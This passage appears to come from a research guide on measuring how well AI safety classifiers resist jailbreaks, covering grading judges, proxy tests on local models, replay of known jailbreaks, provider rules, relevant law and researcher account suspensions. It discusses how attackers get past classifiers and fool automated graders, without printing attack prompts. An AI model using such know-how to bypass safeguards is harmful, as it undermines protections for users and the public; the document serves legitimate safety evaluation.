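The final system's refusal rate comes from a silent deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Its classifiers needed 3.5% as much computing power as the separate input and output classifiers.

The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate of discovery, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If discoveries happen at random, attackers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, they would find one or none about 48% of the time, so the table is weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the two-stage one. Treating discoveries as random also makes the evidence look stronger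 than it is, because one person's queries build on each other. The exercises also differed in payments, questions and the Claude models under attack.

A zero in the table also depends on who did the testing. Expert attackers outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Government bodies have joined some of these tests. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for attacking versions of their system. More recently, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement says that no tester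 had found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity tasks. It gives one combined total and no separate results, so readers cannot tell how much of the testing was independent of the company. Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### Deciding whether an answer counts

All these results depend on someone deciding whether an answer was harmful enough to count. Early studies often searched answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without one as a successful jailbreak. But an answer without such a phrase can still be off topic, leave out the essential part or get it wrong.

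Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, measured how much difference this makes. They ran 660 attack prompts on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, discarded answers with refusal phrases and labelled 330 of the others by hand. They counted an answer as a success if the model had understood the request and given a complete, clear reply. Their published scores imply that 73 of the 330 answers (22%) were successes. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success would have given all 330, about four and a half times as many.

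StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was an influential attempt to solve this problem. It uses a language model to decide whether an answer is a refusal, then to score how specific and convincing the answer is. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 80.9% of the 330 answers, slightly more than the 77.9% that a program would get by calling every answer a failure. It recognised only about a quarter of the successes.

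Wu and colleagues tested the same method on 262 other answers with human labels. It matched 92% of the labels and identified every success. They scored the answers with Gemini 3 Flash, whereas Huang and colleagues had used GPT-4o mini, and the answers were different as well. A researcher therefore cannot rely on a judge's published accuracy and should compare the judge with human labels on a sample of her own answers.

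The newer judges do better on the tests in their own papers. JailMeter splits an answer into pieces, picks out those relevant to the original question and judges only those. It matched 97.3% of the human labels, and a smaller version matched 95.2%. The smaller version has about 7 billion parameters, so a researcher could run it on her own machine and avoid sending harmful answers to a hosted judge. Agreement would probably be somewhat lower on her own data, because Huang and colleagues wrote the criterion, labelled the answers and built the judge.

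Wu and colleagues' method, which looks up each step of an answer on the web, agreed with 91.6% of the labels in their set of 262, no better than StrongREJECT. It was better at rejecting procedures that would not work. The researchers took 137 harmless how-to guides and rearranged the steps so that some came before others they depended on. Among the guides that each method had accepted in the right order, Wu and colleagues' method rejected 61% of the rearranged versions and StrongREJECT rejected 1.5%.

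The two papers also measured different things. An answer can be complete and clear but wrong, or have correct steps in the right order but too little detail to follow. Wu and colleagues found that their own checks passed some vague instructions for this reason. The researcher should decide which of these properties matters for her question before choosing a judge.

Even an accurate judge can distort the result when useful answers are rare. If a judge recognises a share *s* of the useful answers and wrongly counts a share *f* of the useless ones, and the true rate is *p*, the researcher will report

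*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

JailMeter's scores imply that it counts 94.5% of the answers that would be useful to an attacker (*s*) and wrongly counts about 1.9% of the rest (*f*). Suppose a product gives 1,000 replies without refusing, perhaps because its developer steers it towards harmless answers, and only ten would be useful to an attacker. JailMeter would count about 29, nearly three times the true number. A tester can correct for the expected errors by estimating the true rate, *p*, as (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). But the estimate of *f* comes from five mistakes on 257 answers, so the correction is rough. With only about 29 answers to check, it is better for a person to read them all.

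Anthropic had trouble with its own judges. In the first paid exercise, some answers scored well because they were long and full of loosely related technical detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* concludes that the attackers had mainly exploited the grading rather than the safeguards. In the public demonstration, the automated judge refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions. Still, a judge with safety training may refuse to grade the most harmful answers, which are the ones a researcher most needs graded.

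On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, but it understood that the concern was a reported way round Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a testers' report that it believed lay behind the order, and it argued that other public models could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in the reporting of security flaws, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that it showed a bypass and described the model's behaviour as ordinary defensive work. She told *The Atlantic*, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic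 was not paying her. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to reverse the restriction, though Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, and Anthropic says it added new safeguards. The accounts of the report come from the company and from a reader it chose, so they cannot settle whether the government had good reason to worry. Anthropic says that it and governments have no agreed scale for a jailbreak's severity, and the episode shows what can happen without one. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it does so, how easily people could use it for harm and how easily they could discover it.

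### Local models, harmless tasks and stored answers

A researcher who cannot test the live product can estimate parts of the calculation by other means.

She can run the prompts that her classifier missed on a local open-weight model and count how often it complies. This measures P(C | I) for that model, but the result may not transfer well to a commercial one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused nearly all the high-risk biology prompts that the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had rarely refused. If a company's earlier model is such a poor guide to its next one, there is little reason to expect an unrelated open-weight model to be a good guide.

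Testing on a local model could overstate or understate how well an attack works on a current product. Huang and colleagues ran 11 published attack methods against four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates fell in newer models, so an old local model may comply more often than a current product. But some small models resisted better than large ones because they could not follow the complicated prompts, so a small local model may make an attack look weaker than it is. These results are for whole methods, so they don't show whether an individual prompt that works on a Llama model will work on a GPT model.

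The local set-up also lacks the provider's classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the main influence on how well Anthropic's guarded systems resist attack. She cannot make up for their absence by choosing a better local model.

Local models are more reliable for comparisons than for absolute figures. If she wants to know which of two input classifiers prevents more harmful answers, she can test both with several local models that refuse at different rates. If the same classifier does better every time, it will probably do better with other models too. For an absolute figure, she should give a range. If the input classifier has a 5% miss rate, the output classifier has a 60% miss rate and half the answers are useful, the result ranges from 0.15% when the model complies 10% of the time to 1.35% when it complies 90% of the time.

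Harmless tasks make it easier to study how useful a jailbroken model's answers are. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse questions in subjects where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and biology, then applied jailbreaks and marked the answers right or wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 92% on mathematics, according to Wu and colleagues' summary. The method produces no dangerous text and doesn't need a judge to guess whether an answer would work.

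Cunningham and colleagues used a similar test on two attacks against Anthropic's older classifiers. They gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPQA Diamond. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

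What helped these attacks get past the classifiers also made the answers worse, which is evidence that the steps in the calculation can depend on each other in the defender's favour. But the size of the effect varied greatly between only two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that degrade the answers less. If usefulness in the second example were 10% instead of 50%, the chance of harm would fall from 1.2% to 0.24%. She would need to measure the loss for each kind of attack in her set before using a figure like 10%.

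Huang and colleagues object that mathematics and biology questions may not resemble real malicious requests. A jailbreak that ruins a long calculation might do little damage to a model's direct recall of facts. A refusal that researchers train into a model for an experiment may also be easier or harder to bypass than a commercial model's refusal to discuss weapons. Harmless tasks are therefore better for measuring how much an attack degrades an answer than for predicting whether the model will answer at all. They also do not exempt a live test from the provider's rules, because putting a harmless question inside a jailbreak is still an attempt to bypass the safeguards.

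If the researcher has complete stored exchanges from earlier attacks, she can run both of her classifiers on each one and count the harmful answers that both miss. This gives her the joint miss rate without the risk of multiplying two rates that she measured separately.

Cunningham and colleagues did much of their development this way, on roughly 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. They used only exchanges from people whose attacks had never served as training data, and set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Their best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. They tested only exchange classifiers, and counted an attack as blocked if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the answer. One comparison was slightly too favourable because they chose the weights for combining two classifiers on the same exchanges they used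 for the test. Equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so this probably had little effect on that result.

Stored answers are limited because an earlier model wrote them for people attacking an earlier defence. A newer model might refuse the same prompts or answer them better, and attackers would try other things against a new classifier. Cunningham and colleagues used the stored exchanges to choose a design, then paid people to attack the finished system.

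With these substitutes, she can estimate everything except how often the current commercial model complies with the prompts that her classifier misses. If the provider lets her measure that, she needs to send only the 100 prompts out of 2,000 that her classifier would miss. If the model complied with 80 of them, her margin of error would be about eight percentage points, which is small enough to tell the first worked example from the second. She would have to ask the provider to switch off its own classifiers for the test, or her figure would also reflect what they block.

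### What a replay can establish

Replaying a known prompt on a live product can show that a repair has failed, because one useful harmful answer is enough, but a refusal is much weaker evidence that the repair works.

A prompt usually gets onto a list of jailbreaks because it worked at least once, so it may fail on a retest even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a researcher has 100 such prompts and each works 30% of the time. If she sends each prompt once, about 70 will fail, and she could easily conclude that the provider had blocked 70% of the attacks. To avoid this mistake, she needs the success rate on the old version, measured with the same number of attempts and the same judge. A provider can keep the old version for this purpose, but an outsider often can't access it after an update.

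A product can also pass a replay by refusing too much. Anthropic's prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, would probably have stopped most old jailbreaks. The researcher should therefore pair each attack with a few harmless prompts on the same subject. If the product now refuses those too, the provider has stopped the attack in a way that also blocks ordinary users' harmless requests.

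Modern classifiers catch old prompts particularly easily. Anthropic trains its classifiers on new attacks that a language model generates from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, so a published prompt may closely resemble an attack the classifier has already learned to catch. When Anthropic replayed attacks made on its prototype against an improved version, fewer succeeded, although the new version refused only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* warns that this result may overstate the new version's robustness, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

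For the same reason, a low success rate on a fixed list cannot show that a product would resist attackers who adapt. The researcher would learn more by taking a few prompts that target flaws the provider says it has fixed, and retesting them after each update, than by sending all 2,000 once. She should record the date and model version each time so the provider can trace any success to a particular change.

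## Provider rules, authorised testing and the law

Whether a researcher may retest even a few prompts on a hosted product depends first on her contract with the provider. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that anyone who breaks the provider's usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses, also breaks its terms of service. Criminal and copyright law matter too, but for most studies of old jailbreaks the contract is the more immediate obstacle.

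### What the providers forbid

Anthropic's ban on unauthorised jailbreaking covers only intentional attempts to bypass its guardrails, and the company says that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A chemistry student whose homework question triggers a classifier has therefore not broken the rule, and neither has a researcher whose harmless control questions trigger one. A researcher who sends 2,000 published jailbreaks can't plausibly claim that the attempts were unintentional.

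OpenAI's rule is broader. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and, as a separate item, "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI does not define the second phrase. Read literally, it covers tests that do not bypass any safeguards, such as sending XSTest's safe questions to ChatGPT to see how many it refuses. OpenAI does permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission appears among its rules on training other models and applies only within their limits. The permission clearly covers comparing mathematics scores, but it probably does not override the policy's specific ban on safety testing.

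That ban goes back at least to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, and was probably new then. OpenAI's January 2024 policy let people circumvent safeguards with the company's support or for research under its publication policy. The October 2025 text has no such exception for research. OpenAI described that revision in its changelog only as a move to one set of policies for all its products, so the reason for the change is unclear.

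OpenAI's contract with business customers and developers who use its programming interface (API) has also become stricter. An older version, the *Business Terms*, banned bypassing safeguards only indirectly, through the usage policy, and allowed suspension for "repeated or material violations" of company policy. Under the Services Agreement of May 2025, customers may not bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and OpenAI can suspend them for any violation.

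A suspension can affect people who didn't send the prompts. The customer under this agreement is an organisation, which is responsible for everything its users do. OpenAI can ask it to close one user's account, but can also suspend the whole organisation. If a doctoral student replays jailbreaks through a university account, her colleagues could lose their access.

She could also expose the university to larger claims. The agreement rules out most claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, unless the customer has broken the restrictions on use. Total liability is still capped at twelve months' payments unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but OpenAI could argue that a planned breach was wilful. OpenAI has little to gain from suing over a few old prompts, but the university's lawyers may still object to the risk.

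OpenAI's terms are more lenient for US federal agencies. The version of the agreement that the government approved on 30 April 2026 keeps the ban on bypassing safeguards, but it lets OpenAI suspend an agency only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency.

Google and xAI have similar bans with stated exceptions. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 forbids manipulating a model to bypass its safety filters. Google decides whether to make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy exempted its official red team and anyone else with the company's approval.

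### The rules in each set-up

A researcher who runs a downloaded classifier on stored prompts uses no hosted service, so no provider's usage policy applies. She only has to follow the licences of the classifier and the dataset.

The licences of some local open-weight models also restrict this kind of test. Meta's policies for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 forbid intentionally circumventing the models' safety measures, and Google's policy for Gemma 3 has a similar rule. Read literally, these rules forbid her to replay jailbreaks on her own machine. Neither company can see what she runs there, so enforcement is unlikely, but a cautious ethics board might still object. She can avoid the problem by using a model under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which lists forbidden uses. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, are under Apache 2.0.

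If she runs the model on a rented computer, she also has to follow the cloud company's terms, which may depend on the product she rents. For example, Amazon's responsible AI policy bars customers of its AI services from intentionally circumventing safety filters.

If she wants permission to test a live model, she should get it in writing, in a document that overrides the provider's ban. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, an order form (the document in which a customer buys the service) takes priority over the agreement, which takes priority over the usage policies. A sentence in the order form allowing the test would therefore override the ban, but an email from an employee might not. OpenAI also grants case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies, but each covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so she could not pass hers on to a colleague at another university.

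Replaying jailbreaks on a live model without permission breaks the rules of all four companies, even if the tester buys access elsewhere. Anthropic applies its policy to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. It also forbids using several accounts to avoid detection, or a different account to get round a ban. Spreading the prompts over several accounts to stop any account being moved to a stricter configuration during the test would therefore be a second breach.

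Provider rules apply less clearly to a hosted judge model, because a researcher who asks only for a grade is not trying to make it produce anything harmful. Asking it for grading criteria on a weapons question is riskier, since providers also ban help with weapons.

Two other clauses could apply even to plain grading. OpenAI says people cannot use its services *for* unsolicited safety testing. Taken literally, this includes using an OpenAI model to grade answers from another company's product. Anthropic forbids actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". That wording fits a researcher who has Claude write a script to run jailbreaks on Gemini without Google's permission, although Anthropic probably had scams in mind, since it lists the clause among fraudulent and abusive practices.

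Both clauses are much harder to apply if the answers came from a local model whose licence allows the test. A researcher who still wants a hosted model to grade the answers can describe the study to the provider and ask whether that is acceptable.

### Training a classifier on a hosted model's labels

Researchers who use a hosted model to label prompts may later want to train a classifier on those labels. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, but its Services Agreement contains a "Permitted Exception". Under OpenAI's May 2025 definition, customers may use output to develop models whose main purpose is to classify or organise data, as long as they do not distribute those models or offer them commercially to others. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records a newer version of the agreement dated 1 January 2026, so researchers should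 check the definition there. The exception remains, since OpenAI's November 2026 usage policies still refer to it.

The exception suits a company that wants a filter for its own product. It suits academic research less well, because researchers often publish their classifiers so that others can check and use them, and a published classifier falls outside the exception. It then matters whether the classifier competes with OpenAI. The 2026 policies apply to models meant as alternatives to, or substitutes for, OpenAI's models or services. OpenAI runs its own moderation service, so a published classifier that does the same job is arguably a substitute.

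OpenAI's current rules on training cover most of what a researcher might do with a hosted labeller. They apply to labels, scores and grading rubrics, to the use of a model to select or check training data, and to output first obtained for an evaluation and later used for training. If a researcher asks an OpenAI model to label 2,000 prompts to test a classifier, then trains a public guard model on the same labels a year later, the training could break the rules even though she sent no new queries. She should therefore record which model produced each label.

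Anthropic is stricter and requires users to get its authorisation before training any AI model on Claude's outputs, with no exception for classifiers.

| What she does with the labels | OpenAI, business agreement | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Measures a finished classifier | The training rules allow it | The training rule does not apply |
| Trains a classifier and keeps it private | The Permitted Exception allows it | She needs authorisation |
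| Trains a classifier and publishes it | Outside the exception, and forbidden if it is a substitute | She needs authorisation |

The exception is in OpenAI's business agreement, while its *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to ChatGPT and other services for individuals, so the exception may not cover labels from a personal ChatGPT account. If she wants to publish her classifier, human labels or labels from a permissively licensed local model are safer.

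### Who can get permission

Providers choose most of the people who test their models with permission. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI decides who should join a red team and what access to give them. Some testers are government bodies. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and their work has included joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

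Competitors OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety evaluations on each other's publicly released models in summer 2025 and published the results (OpenAI, 2025). Companies will evidently open their models to well-informed critics, but outside researchers lack a rival company's bargaining power.

Researcher access programmes are more open. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered free API credits to approved researchers. The credits do not by themselves authorise jailbreaking, but applicants can use the application to describe the planned prompt replay and ask for written permission.

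Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which adjust safeguards for approved users whose legitimate work, such as some security testing, would otherwise be blocked. Approval does not cover jailbreaking the model. Using an approved account could also spoil her measurement, because its adjusted safeguards would not show how the product behaves for other users.

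Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but most exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, as well as general policy bypasses without demonstrable impact, but OpenAI may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. Few of her 2,000 old prompts are likely to qualify. Google's AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks.

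OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns that accept jailbreaks, and researchers can apply when one opens. Past campaigns covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's HackerOne programme is also limited to one subject, cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. These programmes exist mainly to find new weaknesses, so they are poorly suited to replaying a mixed list of known prompts.

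### OpenAI's safe harbour wording

In November 2025, OpenAI's bug bounty page listed jailbreaks as ineligible for submission or payment and directed reports of them to a separate form. OpenAI still promised "Safe Harbor protection" for research on model issues that followed its rules, so researchers looking for jailbreaks could have some protection. They had to use only their own accounts, avoid disrupting the service and keep the details of vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

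That promise is hard to reconcile with the usage policy then in force, which already banned unsolicited safety testing. According to the bounty page, its terms overrode any conflicting agreement, but the Services Agreement has its own order of precedence, which doesn't include the bounty page. A researcher could argue that OpenAI had solicited such tests by publishing rules for them. That argument is reasonable, but relying on it would be unwise because she could lose her account.

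OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025, updated 20 November) contains no safe harbour promise. It welcomes hackers who act in good faith and refers them to the bounty page for the rules. The text was equally brief in June 2026. According to an OpenAI help page, the policy explains how researchers can request authorisation for testing, but it does not. In a related policy on cataloguing security flaws, OpenAI (2025) also excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them through "dedicated channels".

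None of these documents withdraws the earlier promise. But a researcher should rely on it only if the current bounty page still contains it, and she should save a dated copy of the page before she starts. She can also ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that the promise covers her study.

### Computer crime and copyright

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. Companies can also sue under the act if they show certain kinds of loss, such as costs of at least $5,000 in a year. A few hundred queries would cost a provider far less than that, but the cost of investigating them can also count towards the $5,000.

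In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that a bad purpose is not enough. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Court found that he had not broken the Act because he was allowed to use the database, even though he was not allowed to use it for that purpose.

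A researcher with a valid account is in a similar position to the sergeant, since she may use the chatbot but not for jailbreaking. A prosecution merely for breaking a usage policy is therefore unlikely to succeed. A provider could argue that a safety classifier is a barrier and that a jailbreak bypasses it to reach something off limits. Some uncertainty remains because the Court did not decide whether such limits must be technical or can also come from a contract.

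The risk increases if the provider has closed her account and she returns under another name. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it continued after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. A researcher who loses her account should appeal instead. OpenAI, for example, accepts appeals against its enforcement decisions.

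In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The department also said it would not charge someone merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

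The policy is reassuring, but it binds only federal prosecutors. Companies can still sue, states have their own computer-crime laws, and the department can change the policy. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a "security flaw". OpenAI's policy on cataloguing flaws treats jailbreaks as safety vulnerabilities, separate from technical security ones. Someone who retests a few prompts and reports the results privately would have a much stronger claim to good faith than someone who publishes the answers.

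Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs.

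The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption from section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The office accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, through terms of service and account suspensions. An exemption would not have changed that. The office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

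The decision did not establish that jailbreaking violates copyright law. It supports the view that a researcher's main legal problem is her contract with the provider. It also means she cannot cite a specific exemption for AI research if a provider makes a copyright claim.

### Child sexual abuse material

Good intentions give a researcher the least legal protection in tests that involve child sexual abuse material. US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess such images, including computer-generated ones that look like real children, and has no general exception for safety testing. People who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them have a narrow defence, but a researcher who deliberately tests whether a model will make such images could not safely rely on it.

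These statutes concern images, so a written prompt is in a different legal position, though obscenity law can apply to text. Sending such a prompt to a live model can lead to a report as well as a lost account. OpenAI reports apparent abuse material and related conduct to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic reports what it detects to the relevant authorities. Neither company mentions an exception for researchers. An outsider should remove these prompts from her set before any test that generates answers, and say so in her paper.

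Her results will then leave out one of the most serious harms, which somebody else has to test for. British law made this difficult even for specialists, because generating an image can count as making it, and the legitimate-reason defence covers possession but not making. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to allow authorised testing. Ministers would designate AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can produce this material. The amendment would not protect a university researcher without such a designation.

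A US bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would instead encourage developers to search their training data for known abuse material, and would limit their liability when they follow approved practices. That could reduce the amount of such material in training data, but the bill would not protect someone who tests what a finished model generates.

### External evaluators under the EU code

The European Union has gone furthest towards making outside testing a normal duty of AI developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and companies that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test these models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators after a genuine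 search.

The chapter also provides for testing after release. Companies agree to give a suitable number of evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the company's disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data or endanger public safety. The company can delay publication of the findings only for a limited time.

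Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. These commitments are stronger than those in the companies' ordinary usage policies, but they do not cover everyone with an account. Each company sets its own criteria for accepting evaluators, and the chapter concerns large-scale risks such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. A researcher with a mixed list of old jailbreaks could probably use this route to test only part of the list. She would also need to ask for access to the finished product, not only to a version with few safeguards.

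## Account suspensions and proposals to protect researchers

Providers can suspend anyone who replays jailbreaks without permission, but little public evidence shows how often they suspend researchers. The best-known source, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many people lost accounts, what they had sent or whether they got the accounts back.

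The paper's wider observations come from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues call this sample imperfect because it includes only people who did safety research and leaves out those deterred by the risks. The sample may also be biased in the opposite direction, since people who have lost an account have more reason to join a campaign about suspensions. The paper is good evidence that four companies suspended accounts, but weak evidence of how common suspensions were.

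### The 2024 findings and what has changed

The only case the paper describes in detail concerns copyright, not jailbreaks. In January 2024, the artist Reid Southen and the AI critic Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". During this work, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also made opening a new account hard by blocking payment cards and email addresses. Southen is one of the paper's 23 co-authors, so this description is first-hand but comes from one side of the dispute.

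Longpre and colleagues also compared the published policies of seven companies. The table shows the parts that matter most to someone facing a suspension, as of early 2024.

| Company | Protects safety research | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users a reason | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | No, security research only | Yes | No | No |
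| Inflection | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | No, security research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows adversarial tests if the tester reports the results | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are out of date. According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, people who lose access to Claude or Gemini can now appeal, as ChatGPT users can, although the companies have published no standard time for a decision. OpenAI now tells at least some suspended users the category of violation, but not the activity that triggered the suspension.

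The main finding still holds, because the large providers continue to forbid unauthorised jailbreaking, though OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. The co-authors had also emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy exempted research, but received no reply.

The remark that OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax" is the most likely to be out of date, given the company's current account controls and the news reports of suspensions in 2026.

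### Suspensions reported in 2026

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher who uses the name log4j. About two days earlier, the researcher had begun posting about taking control of a 2025 Samsung television to see what data it collected. OpenAI's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and a button for appeals, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026). The researcher reported losing about $500 in the account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, log4j denied using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities and said they were used only for reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works).

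Eleven days later, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports, based on that screenshot, that the account was restored. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* adds some support, reporting that OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote that users should not lose accounts simply for reverse engineering, that the blocks were largely accidental and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI had not confirmed by 28 October which activity it had flagged, so the link to the television is only an inference from the timing.

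The case shows that OpenAI can mistake permitted security work for abuse. It is less informative about jailbreak research, because log4j was using the model as a tool, not attacking it. OpenAI could apologise to log4j without changing its rules, but a researcher who replays 2,000 jailbreaks has broken them and would need OpenAI to make an exception on appeal.

*So It Begins* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, reports that OpenAI deactivated the account of the television network Real America's Voice for "Election Interference", then restored it and called the decision a mistake. OpenAI's email came to light through Just the News, whose programme the network broadcasts, so the reporting was not independent. Nobody involved was testing a model, but the case is further evidence that OpenAI makes enforcement errors and that an account holder may learn nothing about the cause.

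Other complaints are harder to assess, because nobody has verified them and some of the users may have broken rules that they did not mention. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), collected reports from ChatGPT users who had lost their accounts without notice. One of them said that OpenAI had rejected two appeals, one within a few minutes and the other in about a minute. CafeF mentions a user who said that OpenAI had restored an account about 20 minutes after repeated appeals.

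Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, describes several biology researchers whom Anthropic blocked in 2026. One had reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States. Some had disguised the purpose of their work. In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify a virus, which could have been legitimate research.

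Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether these users meant any harm. It acted on the combination of a sensitive subject and an attempt to hide. Only the company's version of events is available, but it still gives jailbreak researchers a practical reason to be open about who they are. A researcher who uses a false name or hides her location so that the provider will treat her like an ordinary customer will look much more like someone misusing the model when her account is reviewed.

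### Why these cases do not give a suspension rate

Calculating how often providers suspend researchers requires knowing how many researchers have run adversarial tests on live models and how many of them lost their accounts. Longpre and colleagues give neither number. CafeF reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no figures on bans like log4j's. A provider's total for all banned accounts would not help much, because it would also include spammers, fraudsters and people in unsupported countries.

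News coverage can't show how often providers suspend researchers for this kind of testing, since reporters hear about the accounts that providers close and not the ones they leave alone. Many researchers may have replayed old jailbreaks without consequences and had no reason to post about it.

A survey could roughly estimate how often these tests lead to suspension if it recruited people before asking about suspensions. If 300 randomly chosen researchers had each run such a test and none had lost an account, the true rate would probably be below about 1%, by the same calculation as for a classifier that misses none of 300 attacks. The survey would also have to ask what each person had sent, because the suspension rate among people who asked a chatbot for rude jokes could not be used to estimate the risk for someone sending weapons prompts.

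A researcher who plans to replay known adversarial prompts without authorisation cannot estimate her chance of suspension from public evidence, but she can work out what she would lose if her account were suspended.

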